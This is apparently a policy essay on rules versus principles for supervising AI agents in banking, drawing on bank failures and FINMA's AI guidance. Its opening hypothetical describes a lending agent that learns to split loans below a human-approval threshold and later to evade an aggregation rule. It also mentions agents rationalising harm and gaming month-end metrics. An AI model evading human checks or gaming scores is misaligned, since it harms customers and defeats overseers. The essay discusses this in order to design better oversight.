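Suppose an authority requires a person to approve every loan above £25,000, and a bank scores its lending agent on income from completed loans. Approval takes two days, during which one customer in five goes elsewhere. If the bank earns 4% on what it lends, a single £30,000 loan brings in £1,200 if it completes, or £960 on average. Two £15,000 loans need no approval and can both be completed that afternoon, so they bring in the full £1,200. After enough customers, the agent will offer two loans. It can learn to do this without being told about the approval requirement, because smaller loans complete more often in its records. The largest borrowers then get no human check, although the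 requirement was introduced for them.

An investigator who read the agent's instructions would find no plan to evade the rules. The evidence would be in the loan book, as an unusual number of paired loans or a cluster just under £25,000. The authority could respond by adding up all loans to one customer within a week. If the bank then retrains the agent on new data, the agent may start making the second loan on the eighth day.

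Optimisers also find gaps that people would miss, because they try more courses of action. If one in 10,000 gets round a rule, the chance of finding one in n random tries is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That is 0.2% for a person who tries twenty and over 99% for a system that tries 50,000 in simulation.

General requirements are harder to evade in this way. If the bank also has a duty to lend responsibly, splitting the loan breaches that duty whatever the dates. But engineers still have to turn "responsibly" into something they can score or test, even if the agent runs on a language model that can take the principle as an instruction. Black notes that targets are outcomes too, and that British hospitals gamed the precise targets the government set. A principle moves the gap from the law to the firm's own tests, where the supervisor may find it harder to spot, but the firm cannot defend itself by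 pointing to the threshold.

Black recounts how five traders in Citigroup's London office developed an electronic programme that placed sell orders for government bonds on several European markets at once, including orders for more bonds than existed. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices, and disrupted several markets for days. They broke no specific rule, because nobody had anticipated the strategy. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, relied instead on two of its general principles, which require firms to work with due care and to have adequate risk management. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit.

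The FSA had to show that the firm was at fault, which was fairly easy because five people had designed the trades. If an agent had arrived at the same strategy by trial and error, the FSA would have had to find the fault in how the firm tested or limited the agent.

### How firms respond to principles

Firms have to guess how the supervisor will interpret a principle. Black calls the danger of guessing wrong "interpretive risk." It underlies several of her seven paradoxes of principles-based regulation, and it can lead firms to respond in opposite ways.

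Some firms become over-cautious under principles. A bank that is unsure what counts as fair may stick to the supervisor's guidance or copy other banks. When the FSA told firms to show that they treated customers fairly, a small group of consultants sold them broadly similar systems. Black had no detailed research on the effects but thought it reasonable to expect firms' practices to converge. If most banks bought their tests for AI agents from the same few suppliers, the same faulty behaviour could pass at all of them.

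Other firms become opportunistic. Once a compliance department manages interpretive risk like any other risk, it weighs the gain from breaking a requirement against the expected penalty. Suppose a savings agent has drifted towards accounts that earn the bank an extra £3 million a year, and the bank puts the chance of a £20 million penalty at one in ten. The expected penalty is £2 million, so a bank that considers only the money leaves the agent alone. Black acknowledges that firms make similar calculations under detailed rules, but thinks principles may make the problem worse.

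Over time, principles also turn back into detailed rules, because firms ask for certainty and supervisors supply it in guidance, speeches and habits. The rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market did not specify how much of a company's share capital had to be available to the public, but the Exchange worked on a rule of thumb of at least 10%, which regular participants knew and newcomers might not. Harsh enforcement speeds up this process, because firms that expect a penalty for every misreading will demand clear boundaries. But if a supervisor never enforces a principle, firms have little reason to take it seriously.

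The same could happen with the phrase "human in the loop". Suppose a supervisor, pressed to say what the phrase requires, says in a speech that a person should approve any transfer above £1,000. Firms would design their systems around that threshold, and their agents could learn to evade it. The supervisor would in effect have made a rule without the usual consultation.

Principles also require more of a firm's compliance staff, who have to exercise judgement instead of following a checklist. In a PwC survey that Black cites, more than 40% of financial institutions said that their systems for managing operational risk, which includes legal and compliance risk, were significantly less developed than those for market or credit risk. Her last paradox is that principles can help firms and supervisors to trust each other, but hardly work unless some trust already exists.

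### What rules do better

Rules let people know in advance what is allowed. For several years the US state of Montana had no numerical speed limit by day and told drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and prudent". The state's supreme court found this unconstitutionally vague in 1998, and Montana repealed it the following year. Ford, who tells the story, warns that driving is much simpler than securities trading. But an engineer building an agent, like a driver, needs to know the limit beforehand. A firm can write a cap of £5 million directly into the code and test it before launch. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

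Rules also make it easier to treat firms equally. Under a principle, two examiners may judge the same agent differently, and a large bank with a team of lawyers may get more lenient treatment than a small lender. Ford favours rules for the authority's own conduct because securities commissions can impose heavy penalties, and firms should therefore have fixed rights to notice, a hearing and a decision within a set time.

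Finally, rules leave firms less room to argue with a supervisor. A firm told that its fire doors must be a certain size has less to dispute than one told to run a safe system of work. Black reports that detailed rules work better on reluctant or sceptical firms for this reason, and that they also help compliance officers say no to colleagues. This matters more with AI agents, because a bank can produce thousands of pages of test results and fluent explanations that an examiner has no time to check. The agents can also be persuasive, but a hard limit blocks an action whatever explanation they give. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, some agents noticed the harm and explained it away.

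### What principles need from a supervisor

Black (2010) observes in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* that the 2008 financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, and that detailed rules fared little better. Ford argues that weak supervision was at fault, not principles. Her clearest example is a voluntary programme in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw five large investment firms and let them use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. The division in charge had seven staff for the programme and completed no inspections of the firms in the eighteen months before one of them, Bear Stearns, collapsed.

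Ford concludes that a supervisor using principles needs enough staff, reliable information about firms, the expertise to check that information independently, and some scepticism. Otherwise the meaning of a principle "creeps" in the firms' favour, because only they decide what it requires from day to day. She expects this to be worst where products are new or complex and there is no agreed way to measure them, and AI agents fit that description.

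Her defence leaves room for rules. Where the supervisor is weak and the stakes are high, as with the capital banks hold against losses, she would accept a rigid requirement until somebody designs something better. Rigid capital requirements did better in the crisis than poorly supervised flexible ones, but she does not take this to mean that they are better than well-supervised flexible ones. A rigid rule can also hide uncertainty without reducing it.

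Fixed limits on agents could serve as placeholders of this kind. An authority that does not yet understand how savings agents behave could cap how much money they move in a day, then revise the cap as it learns. By the arithmetic above, a limit that applies to every transfer can recover its cost long before it goes out of date.

More generally, Ford suggests that rules work where the drafter can easily describe and check the requirement and expect it to stay valid for some time. Applied to the harms described so far, this test gives roughly the following results.

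| Harm | Where it is visible | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| One order that is far too large | In the order | A rule, built in as a hard limit |
| A large order split into many small ones | In the total over a short period | A rule on the total, with a principle behind it |
| Customers who accept too little for their complaints | In a sample of cases, compared with what the bank owed | A principle, with regular reviews |
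| A harmful trading strategy that nobody foresaw | Often only after the damage | A principle |
| High prices kept up by several dealers' agents | In the prices of all the dealers together | Neither alone, if it applies to one firm at a time |

Most harms in the lower rows depend on reviews, so Ford's point about staff matters most there. In the savings example, 300 firms with four versions a year needed 1,200 reviews. At three days per review, that is 3,600 days of work, or about 16 full-time examiners. If the firms move to monthly versions, the authority needs about 49. Kaplow's comparison, in the simple form above, includes the cost of each review and assumes that every review takes place. An authority with a fixed budget is more likely to keep its 16 examiners and review one version in three. The principle would still apply to the other versions, but nobody outside the firms would check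 them.

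## How banks failed under principles and under detailed rules

Bank failures offer a way to test Ford's claim that weak supervision did more damage than principles. Northern Rock and Credit Suisse failed under mostly general requirements about how a bank should run itself. Lehman Brothers worked around a detailed accounting rule, and many banks scored well under the detailed Basel capital rules shortly before they collapsed.

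### Northern Rock

The FSA required every bank to have adequate financial resources and risk management, and it expected each board to work out what that meant for its own business. No rule capped the share of lending that a bank could fund with short-term borrowing. Northern Rock relied heavily on such borrowing to become the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. When banks stopped lending to each other in August 2007, Northern Rock could not replace the money. The Bank of England provided emergency loans, depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

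The FSA's supervisors had seen little of the bank before then. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports the findings of an internal FSA audit of their work from January 2005 to 9 August 2007. The supervisors held eight meetings with Northern Rock, none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the 2007 meetings took place on a single day and two were by telephone. The average for the five largest retail banks was 43. A department that mainly supervised insurers was in charge of Northern Rock until June 2006, when the bank passed to a team whose only other major firm was an insurer. Three successive heads of department were responsible for it.

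Eighteen months before Northern Rock collapsed, an FSA review panel put the bank on the lightest supervisory regime and extended the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Supervisors did not have to give such panels any developed financial analysis, so the panel had no figures showing how unusual the bank's funding was. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, the FSA's list of problems that a firm had to fix.

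The auditors blamed supervisors for not pursuing the weakness in the business model, managers for not checking the supervisors' work, a shortage of staff, and poor use of the available information. The FSA's board treated these as failures of execution and confirmed its support for "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation" in a press release carried by Mondo Visione. Hector Sants, the chief executive, said it was "impossible to judge" whether proper supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

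The board had an interest in blaming execution, but the meeting figures partly support that explanation, since the largest banks received far more attention under the same principles. Yet two of those banks, RBS and HBOS, needed state rescues in October 2008 despite the extra meetings.

### The Turner Review

Adair Turner became the FSA's chairman shortly before those rescues, and in March 2009 he published *The Turner Review*, a wider account of what had gone wrong. He wrote that "light touch" was a caricature of the FSA's approach, because clear rules had always played a part in it. He blamed the beliefs that markets mostly correct themselves, that a bank's managers can judge its risks better than a regulator can, and that open markets protect customers better than direct intervention does.

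These beliefs led supervisors to check that a bank had the right committees, systems and reporting lines, but seldom to challenge its strategy. When a bank proposed somebody for a senior risk post, they looked for past dishonesty and left the bank to judge technical skill. Turner therefore concluded that even supervisors who met the FSA's standards were not aggressive enough in demanding changes to risky business models.

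A general requirement does not force a supervisor to work this way. Turner's remedy kept the general requirements but had supervisors examine strategies, compare banks and raise capital requirements when a strategy looked dangerous. It also relied on 280 extra staff, whom the FSA had begun hiring after Northern Rock.

Detailed rules had contributed to the neglect as well. The FSA committed many of its most skilled people to negotiating and implementing Basel II, the international capital standard. Turner thought in hindsight that this left too little attention for banks' trading books, whose capital rules Basel II had barely changed, and for the risk of banks running out of cash, which brought down Northern Rock. Kaplow's comparison of costs would include the staff time spent writing and applying a complicated rule, but not the risks neglected in the meantime.

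Turner also compared four countries and found no clear correlation between supervisory style and success. The United States and Spain supervised banks intensively and in some ways by rules. A single US agency had more than 30 staff on site at a bank of Citibank's size, while a major UK bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors even after the planned increase, none permanently on site. Canada's approach was much like the UK's. Yet Spain and Canada had suffered less than the US and the UK.

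Turner's comparison covered only four countries and dates from early 2009, so it cannot settle the matter. Three years later, Spain had to ask the other euro countries for up to €100 billion to rescue its banks. The reasons Turner suggested for Spain's and Canada's relative success are still relevant because they were specific requirements. Spanish banks had to set money aside in good years, and Canadian borrowers with a deposit below 20% had to insure the mortgage. Canada also capped banks' total assets relative to their capital. On this reading, Canada combined a modest number of supervisors with a few strict limits on important quantities.

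### Credit Suisse

In Switzerland, the Banking Act requires a bank to have appropriate organisation and risk management. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) sets out most of the detail in circulars. Under its circular on pay, a bank should cut bonuses sharply or drop them after poor results, but another of the circular's principles lets the bank depart from this if it explains why. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) calls the law on governance "very principle-based".

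FINMA is very unlikely to have missed the problems at Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks. From 2020 to 2022 it had the equivalent of about 58 full-time staff supervising Credit Suisse and the other global bank, UBS. Outside auditors and investigators added 37 person-years of work annually at Credit Suisse alone. In 2020 FINMA gave Credit Suisse its worst rating. By December 2023 FINMA's record on the bank was as follows.

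| What FINMA did at Credit Suisse | Number |
|---|---|
| On-site reviews, 2018–2022 | 108 |
| Points the bank had to act on, 2018–2022 | 382, of which 113 were high-risk or critical |
| Preliminary investigations since 2012 | 43 |
| Reprimands since 2012 | 9 |
| Criminal charges filed since 2012 | 16 |
| Completed proceedings against the bank since 2012 | 11 |
| Completed proceedings against individuals since 2012 | 3 |

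Besides inspecting the bank, FINMA raised its target for the bank's core capital from 14.3% to 18.2% of risk-weighted assets, and later to 20%. After two of the bank's clients, Greensill and Archegos, collapsed in 2021, FINMA wrote to the chairman that it doubted management could handle difficult situations. By late 2022 the bank had replaced 11 of its 13 executive board members. FINMA also ordered the bank to record what each of about 600 senior managers was responsible for.

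FINMA had limited influence over the bank's pay. Over ten years the bank paid more than CHF 33 billion in bonuses and other variable pay while losing CHF 2.1 billion in total. In 2017 FINMA pressed for lower bonuses, and the bank replied that restructuring costs and fines from old cases had distorted its results. FINMA accepted this because it saw no legal basis for refusing.

FINMA loosened a capital requirement for the bank's parent company. A change in Swiss accounting law on valuing subsidiaries was about to reduce the capital the parent could report. In a 2017 ruling, FINMA granted a "regulatory filter", which let the parent calculate its capital ratio as if the law had stayed the same. FINMA expected the filter to add about CHF 8 billion of capital, but it added CHF 15.3 billion when the bank first applied it in 2019. According to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct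 of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the parent's ratio without the filter would have fallen from 10% in late 2019 to 5% in the third quarter of 2022, far less than the rules required.

In October 2022 a journalist tweeted that a large bank was on the brink of collapse. The tweet set off rumours about Credit Suisse, and customers withdrew more than CHF 100 billion. Another run began in March 2023, and on 19 March the authorities arranged for UBS to take over the bank, even though it had met its capital and liquidity requirements.

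FINMA blamed the bank's management for the failure and pointed to powers it lacked. FINMA could not fine banks, could publish its proceedings only in exceptional cases, and had no Senior Managers Regime. To act against a manager, it had to prove that their own conduct had caused a serious breach, which was difficult in a bank where overlapping committees made many decisions.

The parliamentary committee agreed that years of mismanagement had caused the crisis and found no official misconduct behind it. But it was less convinced that FINMA had lacked the means to act. FINMA had repeated some demands in letters for years while very rarely issuing formal rulings, which the committee thought would be easier to enforce. The committee considered the regulatory filter lawful but inappropriate, although Swissinfo notes that the committee's report also cited a legal assessment that it was appropriate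 at the time. The committee also criticised the government for being slow to create a public guarantee for emergency loans to banks. FINMA opened proceedings against eight managers. Three ended when the managers agreed to stay out of senior posts in the industry, and five were still pending.

FINMA had an interest in concluding that it needed more powers. The committee's criticism does not show that formal rulings would have worked either, since the misconduct continued despite 11 completed FINMA proceedings against the bank.

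### The Swiss reforms so far

FINMA has publicly asked since April 2023 for the power to fine banks and for a senior managers regime. FINMA (2024) told the inquiry that its international peers already had these tools, and that it also wanted to be able to intervene earlier.

None of this was law by early December 2026. The government adopted its bill on bank capital on 22 April 2026 (Bahar, 2026) and amended the capital ordinance the same day. On 12 August it opened a consultation on the rest of the reform, which covers senior managers, pay, FINMA's powers and crisis planning, according to the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026). The regime for senior managers follows the UK model (CMS, 2026), and Starling reports that it would require banks with 250 or more employees to document who is responsible for key decisions.

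FINMA wants the measures adopted together. The cantonal banks, mostly owned by Switzerland's regional governments, fear that FINMA will become a "Megabehörde", or mega-authority (finews.ch, *Finanzmarktaufsicht*, 2026). On 19 November, the day the consultation closed, the bankers' association demanded fundamental corrections and warned of more expensive credit (finews.ch, *Bankiervereinigung zerzaust das Reformpaket des Bundesrats*, 2026). The government still has to consider the responses and send a bill to parliament.

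The planned regime would specify in advance who is responsible for a decision but let the bank decide what good risk management is. FINMA also suggested writing some of its governance requirements into law or spelling them out in more detail, so that it could enforce them more easily.

### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. This is in effect a loan, so the securities stay on the firm's balance sheet. When the securities were worth at least 105% of the cash, Lehman Brothers instead treated the deal as a sale under SFAS 140, the US accounting standard on such transfers. It called these deals Repo 105.

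Suppose a bank has net assets of $400 billion and capital of $25 billion, so its assets are 16 times its capital. Just before the quarter ends, it hands over $52.5 billion of securities for $50 billion in cash and uses the cash to repay other debts. Its reported assets fall to about $350 billion, or 14 times its capital. A few days later it borrows again and buys the securities back, and the ratio returns to 16. Its risks have not changed, because it was always going to buy the securities back.

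Anton Valukas, the examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Lehman's collapse, told the US Senate that Lehman moved $38.6 billion off its balance sheet in this way at the end of the fourth quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion a quarter later and $50.38 billion a quarter after that (Valukas, 2011). Lehman wanted to show investors that it was reducing its debts, but by mid-2007 it could sell many of its assets only at a heavy loss.

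The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised Lehman under the voluntary programme that Ford criticised, so general requirements and thin staffing were part of this case too. Lehman did not disclose the device, and anyone who relied on its published accounts saw the lower ratio. The law firm Linklaters had given Lehman an opinion supporting the accounting treatment, according to ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*. No authority stopped the practice before Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008.

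CNN Money (2010) reports that the examiner found the executives' conduct ranged from honest errors to "actionable balance sheet manipulation", meaning there were grounds for a lawsuit. He also blamed a business model that rewarded excessive risk, and said that government agencies had made matters worse. But he considered Lehman's plight more a consequence than a cause of the worsening economy. Repo 105 hid the firm's debts but did not create them.

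His complaint about the accounts did not depend on whether the securities were worth 105% of the cash. Lehman could meet that threshold and still mislead its investors, in breach of its general duty to give them a fair picture. The Citigroup bond traders in Black's example broke no specific rule either, and the FSA acted against them under general principles. In both cases, however, the general duty was applied only after the damage had occurred.

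### Basel risk weights

Basel rules come from a committee of central banks and supervisors, and each country writes them into its own law. They mainly require a bank to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Each asset counts in proportion to its supposed riskiness, so a safe government bond may count as zero, while an ordinary business loan counts in full. Basel II let large banks estimate many of the weights with their own models if the supervisor approved.

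Suppose one bank has £2 billion of capital and £100 billion of mortgages, to which its model gives an average risk weight of 15%. Its risk-weighted assets are £15 billion, so its ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets is 13.3%. Another bank has £8 billion of capital and £100 billion of business loans that count in full, so its ratio is 8%. The mortgage bank would be wiped out by a 2% loss on its assets, although its higher ratio makes it look safer. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total unweighted assets, would be 2% for the mortgage bank and 8% for the other. If house prices fell, a supervisor who watched only the risk-weighted ratio would worry more about the business lender, although the mortgage bank would be in more danger.

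Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros, then at the Bank of England, tested the two ratios in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*. They looked at about 100 large banks at the end of 2006 and asked which measures distinguished those that later failed from those that survived. The simple leverage ratio did, but the risk-weighted ratio had no statistically significant relationship with failure. They attributed this to complicated formulas fitting the past too closely when there are few crises to learn from.

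Later work mostly supports them on large banks. Aikman et al. found that simple indicators often did better than complex ones in a sample of large banks from several countries. In simulations, they found that this is more likely when data are scarce and extreme losses are common. One of their indicators, loans divided by deposits, would have singled out Northern Rock. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio did better for large banks but that both ratios were important for smaller ones.

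The result may also depend on the crisis. For US banks that failed between 1989 and 1993, the two ratios predicted failure equally well up to two years ahead, and the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor over longer periods. Mortgage-related assets with low risk weights caused many of the losses in 2008. The risk-weighted ratio might predict failure better in a crisis that began with business loans.

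A measure that predicts failure can also lose some of its value once it becomes a requirement. A leverage requirement makes a bank hold the same capital against every asset, which gives it a reason to choose riskier ones. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability*, found that banks do take slightly more risk under such a requirement, but that the extra capital more than makes up for it. Complexity may not be the main fault, since a simple rule set at the wrong level would not have saved many banks either. Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont (2023), in *Are Basel III requirements up to the task?*, used US data from 2000 to 2018 and concluded that even the newer Basel III minimums are too low.

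### What these cases can prove

These cases are all failures, so they are a poor sample for comparing principles with rules. UBS operated under the same Swiss law and supervisor as Credit Suisse and was strong enough to buy it, although UBS had itself needed a state rescue in 2008. A proper comparison would require knowing how many banks survived under each approach and how risky those banks were to begin with.

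No case is a pure example of either approach. Northern Rock and Credit Suisse had to meet detailed capital rules as well as general requirements, and Lehman's accounts followed a detailed standard while the SEC supervised its capital loosely. Each bank also faced several other problems at once, including poor management, a weak business model and a market panic.

Weak supervision is a good explanation for Northern Rock, where hardly anyone was watching, and a plausible one for Lehman. It explains Credit Suisse only if "weak" refers to enforcement. FINMA watched the bank closely, understood its problems and recorded them, but could not or did not force the bank to fix them. More staff would probably have added to its list of 382 points without changing the outcome.

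The evidence favours Ford's view that supervision matters more than the choice between rules and principles, but that choice still made some difference. A general standard on pay that allowed exceptions gave FINMA little to enforce, whereas a fixed limit on bonuses in loss-making years would have been hard to dispute. Lehman's accountants, by contrast, could get round a rule only because it set a precise threshold.

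### Lessons for software that changes every week

The clearest lesson from Northern Rock is that supervisors should review a firm again when it changes, regardless of the schedule. An agent that a bank updates weekly would go through about 156 versions in the three years that the FSA allowed between major reviews. Even FINMA's roughly 20 on-site reviews a year at each large bank had to cover the entire bank. A supervisor could instead require a review whenever a measure changes, such as the share of customers who lose money on a transfer.

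Repo 105 worked because outsiders saw Lehman's leverage only at the end of each quarter. An agent scored on a month-end figure could learn to improve it for a day without any lawyer or accountant suggesting it. Software can record what it does continuously, which makes this easier to catch. If the bank in the Repo 105 example had spent seven days of a 90-day quarter at 14 times its capital and the rest at 16, its daily average would have been about 15.8.

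The research on simple ratios may apply even more strongly to agents than to banks. Data on bank crises are scarce because crises are rare, but a week-old version of an agent has almost no record. A complicated risk score fitted to earlier versions may be a poor guide to its risk, while a limit on how much money it can move does not depend on prediction.

FINMA struggled to change Credit Suisse because it was asking thousands of people to change their habits, whereas a bank can switch off an agent or restore last week's version in minutes. The power to order a halt should therefore be more effective with an agent than with a bank's culture, as long as the bank can manage without the agent. If it has let go of the staff who used to do the work, a halt could leave customers unable to make payments. Agents have no direct equivalent of bonuses, but the score an agent is designed to raise plays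 a similar role, and a supervisor can ask to see it.

The largest difference between these bank failures and failures of automated systems is speed. Northern Rock's funding became riskier over years, and Credit Suisse declined for a decade, so their supervisors had time to act. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of a faulty software release.

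AI agents are easier to investigate in one respect, because a bank can run an old version on the same data, change one instruction and see whether the harm recurs. The result is approximate, since random variation and the reactions of other agents also affect it. Sants could not judge whether better supervision would have saved Northern Rock, because nobody could run those years again. Rerunning an agent works only if the bank has kept the old version, its instructions and its logs. The Swiss parliamentary committee reported 91 weeks after the takeover of Credit Suisse, and a bank that updated an agent weekly would have made about 90 updates in that time.

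## How Swiss supervision reaches AI agents

Switzerland has no statute on AI. When a Swiss bank uses an AI agent, FINMA supervises that use under the same kind of general duties that it applied to Credit Suisse. How much FINMA can demand depends on the legal instrument it relies on.

### From statute to ruling

The Banking Act, passed by parliament, sets general duties on organisation and risk management, and ordinances add detail. The Federal Council, the Swiss government, issues most ordinances, and FINMA issues its own where a statute authorises it to. Statutes and ordinances bind every firm they cover.

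FINMA also publishes circulars explaining how it interprets and applies the law. Circular 2023/1, for example, covers operational risk, the risk of losses from failed procedures, people or systems, or from outside events. A circular cannot add to the law, and a court may interpret the law differently, but firms have good reason to follow circulars because FINMA applies them to everyone. FINMA's guidance has less weight. It describes problems FINMA has seen and what it expects of firms, but creates no new duties.

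FINMA uses these instruments together. In April 2026 it published guidance on digital fraud, and the law firm CMS traces the expectations in it to the Banking Act, the Banking Ordinance and Circular 2023/1. Ignoring the guidance does not in itself break the law, but FINMA can argue that a bank without proper fraud controls has broken the Act, and the guidance makes it hard for the bank to claim it had no warning.

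Licensed audit firms do part of the supervision. A bank normally chooses and pays its own audit firm, which checks whether the bank complies and reports to FINMA. FINMA also inspects firms itself. FINMA's *Annual Report 2025* reports 113 on-site inspections for that year, mainly at large banks, and 43 at insurers. FINMA wants to do more of its own inspections and rely less on auditors.

An auditor can quickly check whether a bank has a policy on testing agents. To find out whether the savings agent still serves its customers, the auditor needs data on individual transfers and someone who can analyse them. An annual audit would also come after the agent had been updated many times.

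If FINMA suspects a breach, it can open proceedings and issue a binding ruling. It can confiscate profits, bar individuals from senior posts, withdraw the firm's licence, file criminal complaints or order the firm to restore compliance. It still cannot impose fines. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss financial regulator significantly more active in 2025*, FINMA concluded significantly more proceedings that year.

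A bank generally needs no approval from FINMA before deploying an agent. If the savings agent starts to harm customers, FINMA could order the bank to suspend it or limit its transfers. To defend that order in court, FINMA would have to show that the bank's organisation or risk management fell short of the law, not just that the bank had departed from guidance.

### The same duty whoever does the work

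FINMA calls its approach technology-neutral. A law firm's article on the legal website Mondaq cites a Federal Supreme Court ruling, ATF 141 II 103, in support. The case concerned the trading volumes above which the law treats a firm as a securities dealer. According to the article, the ruling means that the same thresholds and duties apply whether people or algorithms do the work.

This means a firm cannot avoid the need for a licence by arguing that software placed the orders. A volume threshold is easy to apply to software because it only requires adding up the trades. It is much harder to say what "appropriate organisation" requires when an agent does the work. A bank can supervise a clerk with training, a manager and an annual appraisal, but an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day needs other controls, and technology neutrality does not determine which ones.

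### What FINMA found when it looked at AI

FINMA explained its approach to AI most fully in Guidance 08/2024, *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence*, published on 18 December 2024. FINMA (2024) reported findings from discussions with firms and its first inspections devoted to AI. Under seven headings, it described weaknesses it had "observed" and practices whose presence it had "assessed". It rarely stated requirements outright, so firms have to infer that FINMA expects the practices it checked for.

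| Area | Weakness FINMA found | What FINMA looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Firms concentrated on data protection and paid less attention to errors, bias and instability. Some could not tell whether a product they had bought contained AI. | Clear responsibilities, testing requirements and staff training. For outsourced AI, extra tests and contract terms on liability. |
| Inventory and risk classification | Narrow definitions of AI, incomplete lists and inconsistent criteria for risky uses | A broad definition, a complete list and a risk class for each application |
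| Data quality | No requirements or controls at some firms | Internal rules to keep data complete, correct and accessible |
| Tests and ongoing monitoring | Poor choice of performance measures, tests and monitoring | Measures chosen in advance, thresholds for outputs, checks for changes in the input data, and analysis of cases where staff overrode the system |
| Documentation | No central requirements at some firms, and too little detail | For important applications, a record of purpose, data, assumptions, limits, tests and fallback plans |
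| Explainability | Results that firms often could not understand, explain or reproduce | An understanding of what drives the results and how the system behaves under different conditions |
| Independent review | No clear separation between developers and reviewers in some cases, and few reviews of the whole development process | For important applications, an objective and informed opinion that developers take into account |

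FINMA expects more from a firm when an application matters more or is more likely to go wrong. Its factors include the number of customers affected, the degree of autonomy, frequent recalibration and links between several models. By these criteria, a savings agent that moves money for a million customers should receive close attention.

### Whether these practices would catch a changed agent

Suppose the share of the savings agent's transfers that lose customers money rises from 1% to 4% when interest rates fall. Monitoring is the practice most likely to catch this, because it tracks what the agent is doing now.

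FINMA looks for thresholds but lets the bank set them. If the bank checks 200 random transfers a month and raises an alarm when more than 2% of them lost money, it has about a nine in ten chance of noticing the change in the first month. With a threshold of 5%, the chance in any month is less than one in five. The bank could show an auditor either threshold.

A footnote to the guidance comes closest to describing an adaptive agent. The more important, complex and poorly understood an application is, the more weight FINMA gives to checking it before launch, after changes and continuously. FINMA also recommends considering fallback mechanisms in case the AI develops "in an undesirable direction", but does not specify how fast they should work. Monthly sampling and a slow fallback might be good enough for bad savings transfers, but they would not stop four hundred mistaken orders sent within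 a minute.

An inventory shows a change in an agent only if somebody updates its entry. Suppose the bank listed the savings agent as low-risk when it could only suggest transfers, and later let it make them. FINMA treats autonomy as a risk factor, so the agent should move to a higher risk class, but it will stay listed as low-risk unless the bank requires agents to be reclassified whenever they get a new permission.

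Governance matters most when a vendor changes the model. FINMA looked for contract terms on responsibilities and liability, which help settle who pays if something goes wrong. The Mondaq article also recommends a clause requiring the vendor to notify the bank of model changes. The bank needs this notice to retest the agent in time.

Rules on data quality would probably miss the fall in interest rates, because the new rates are correct data, but FINMA warns that historical data can stop being representative when conditions change. If the bank had documented that it tested the agent only while rates were high, someone could see that the assumption of high rates no longer held. The documentation would also record the behaviour the bank approved.

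A FINMA ordinance on insurance supervision requires insurers to identify material changes to their internal models and briefly explain them. This rule is binding, but it does not cover a bank's savings agent.

Explainability work could have exposed the weakness before launch if the bank had tested the agent with falling rates, but it would not alert the bank later. An independent reviewer could object that a 5% threshold is too lax, which nobody else in the process has much reason to do. But the guidance does not set an interval for repeating the review, and a reviewer who approved the agent's development would not see what the agent learned or received afterwards.

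All seven practices apply to one firm at a time, so none would reveal that the agents of three bond dealers had all learned to keep prices high. FINMA can see some activity across firms. It supervises market conduct together with the trading venues, and in 2025 it developed new tools to analyse possible market manipulation. Those tools might detect the dealers' pattern, even if it broke no rule.

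### How much AI there is to watch

On 24 April 2025, FINMA published a survey of about 400 supervised firms. According to the Mondaq article, roughly half already used AI and another quarter planned to within three years. Respondents had an average of five applications in production and nine in development. Among firms that used AI, 91% used generative tools. The figures cover AI applications of every kind, so they do not show how many could act on their own.

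Even if the average of five applications covers only the firms that used AI, the sample had about 1,000 applications in production. FINMA could have inspected only a small share of them in 2025, when its bank inspections focused on money laundering, mortgages and cyber risks. It has to learn about most applications from the firms and their auditors.

The survey also drew attention to firms' growing dependence on a few large technology companies. In a press release that November, FINMA (2025) reported that almost half of the cyber incidents notified to it had involved third parties. FINMA's circular on outsourcing requires contracts for significant functions to give the bank, its auditor and FINMA the right to inspect the provider. This right is useful for checking a data centre, but less useful for understanding why a vendor's new model moves more customers' money than the old one did.

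### FINMA's warnings in 2026

In August 2026 FINMA warned banks and insurers about growing risks from AI and cyber threats, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss financial regulator warns over rising cyberattacks and AI risks* (2026). FINMA addressed AI agents directly in its Risk Monitor for 2026, published on 2 December. This annual report covers the main risks to Swiss finance over the next three years at most. FINMA also uses it to tell firms what it expects of them, as the introduction to *Risikomonitor 2025* (2025) shows.

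FINMA said that AI agents create new operational risks and that firms should assess and monitor them before deployment and throughout operation, according to Moneycab's *Finma erwartet steigende Risiken aus Cyberangriffen und Sanktionen* (2026). It named failures such as bad decisions, exposed data, and systems that miss money laundering or cyber threats, according to EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026). FINMA wants stronger governance, limits on what agents can access, and monitoring. It is also examining when a person should review an agent's actions.

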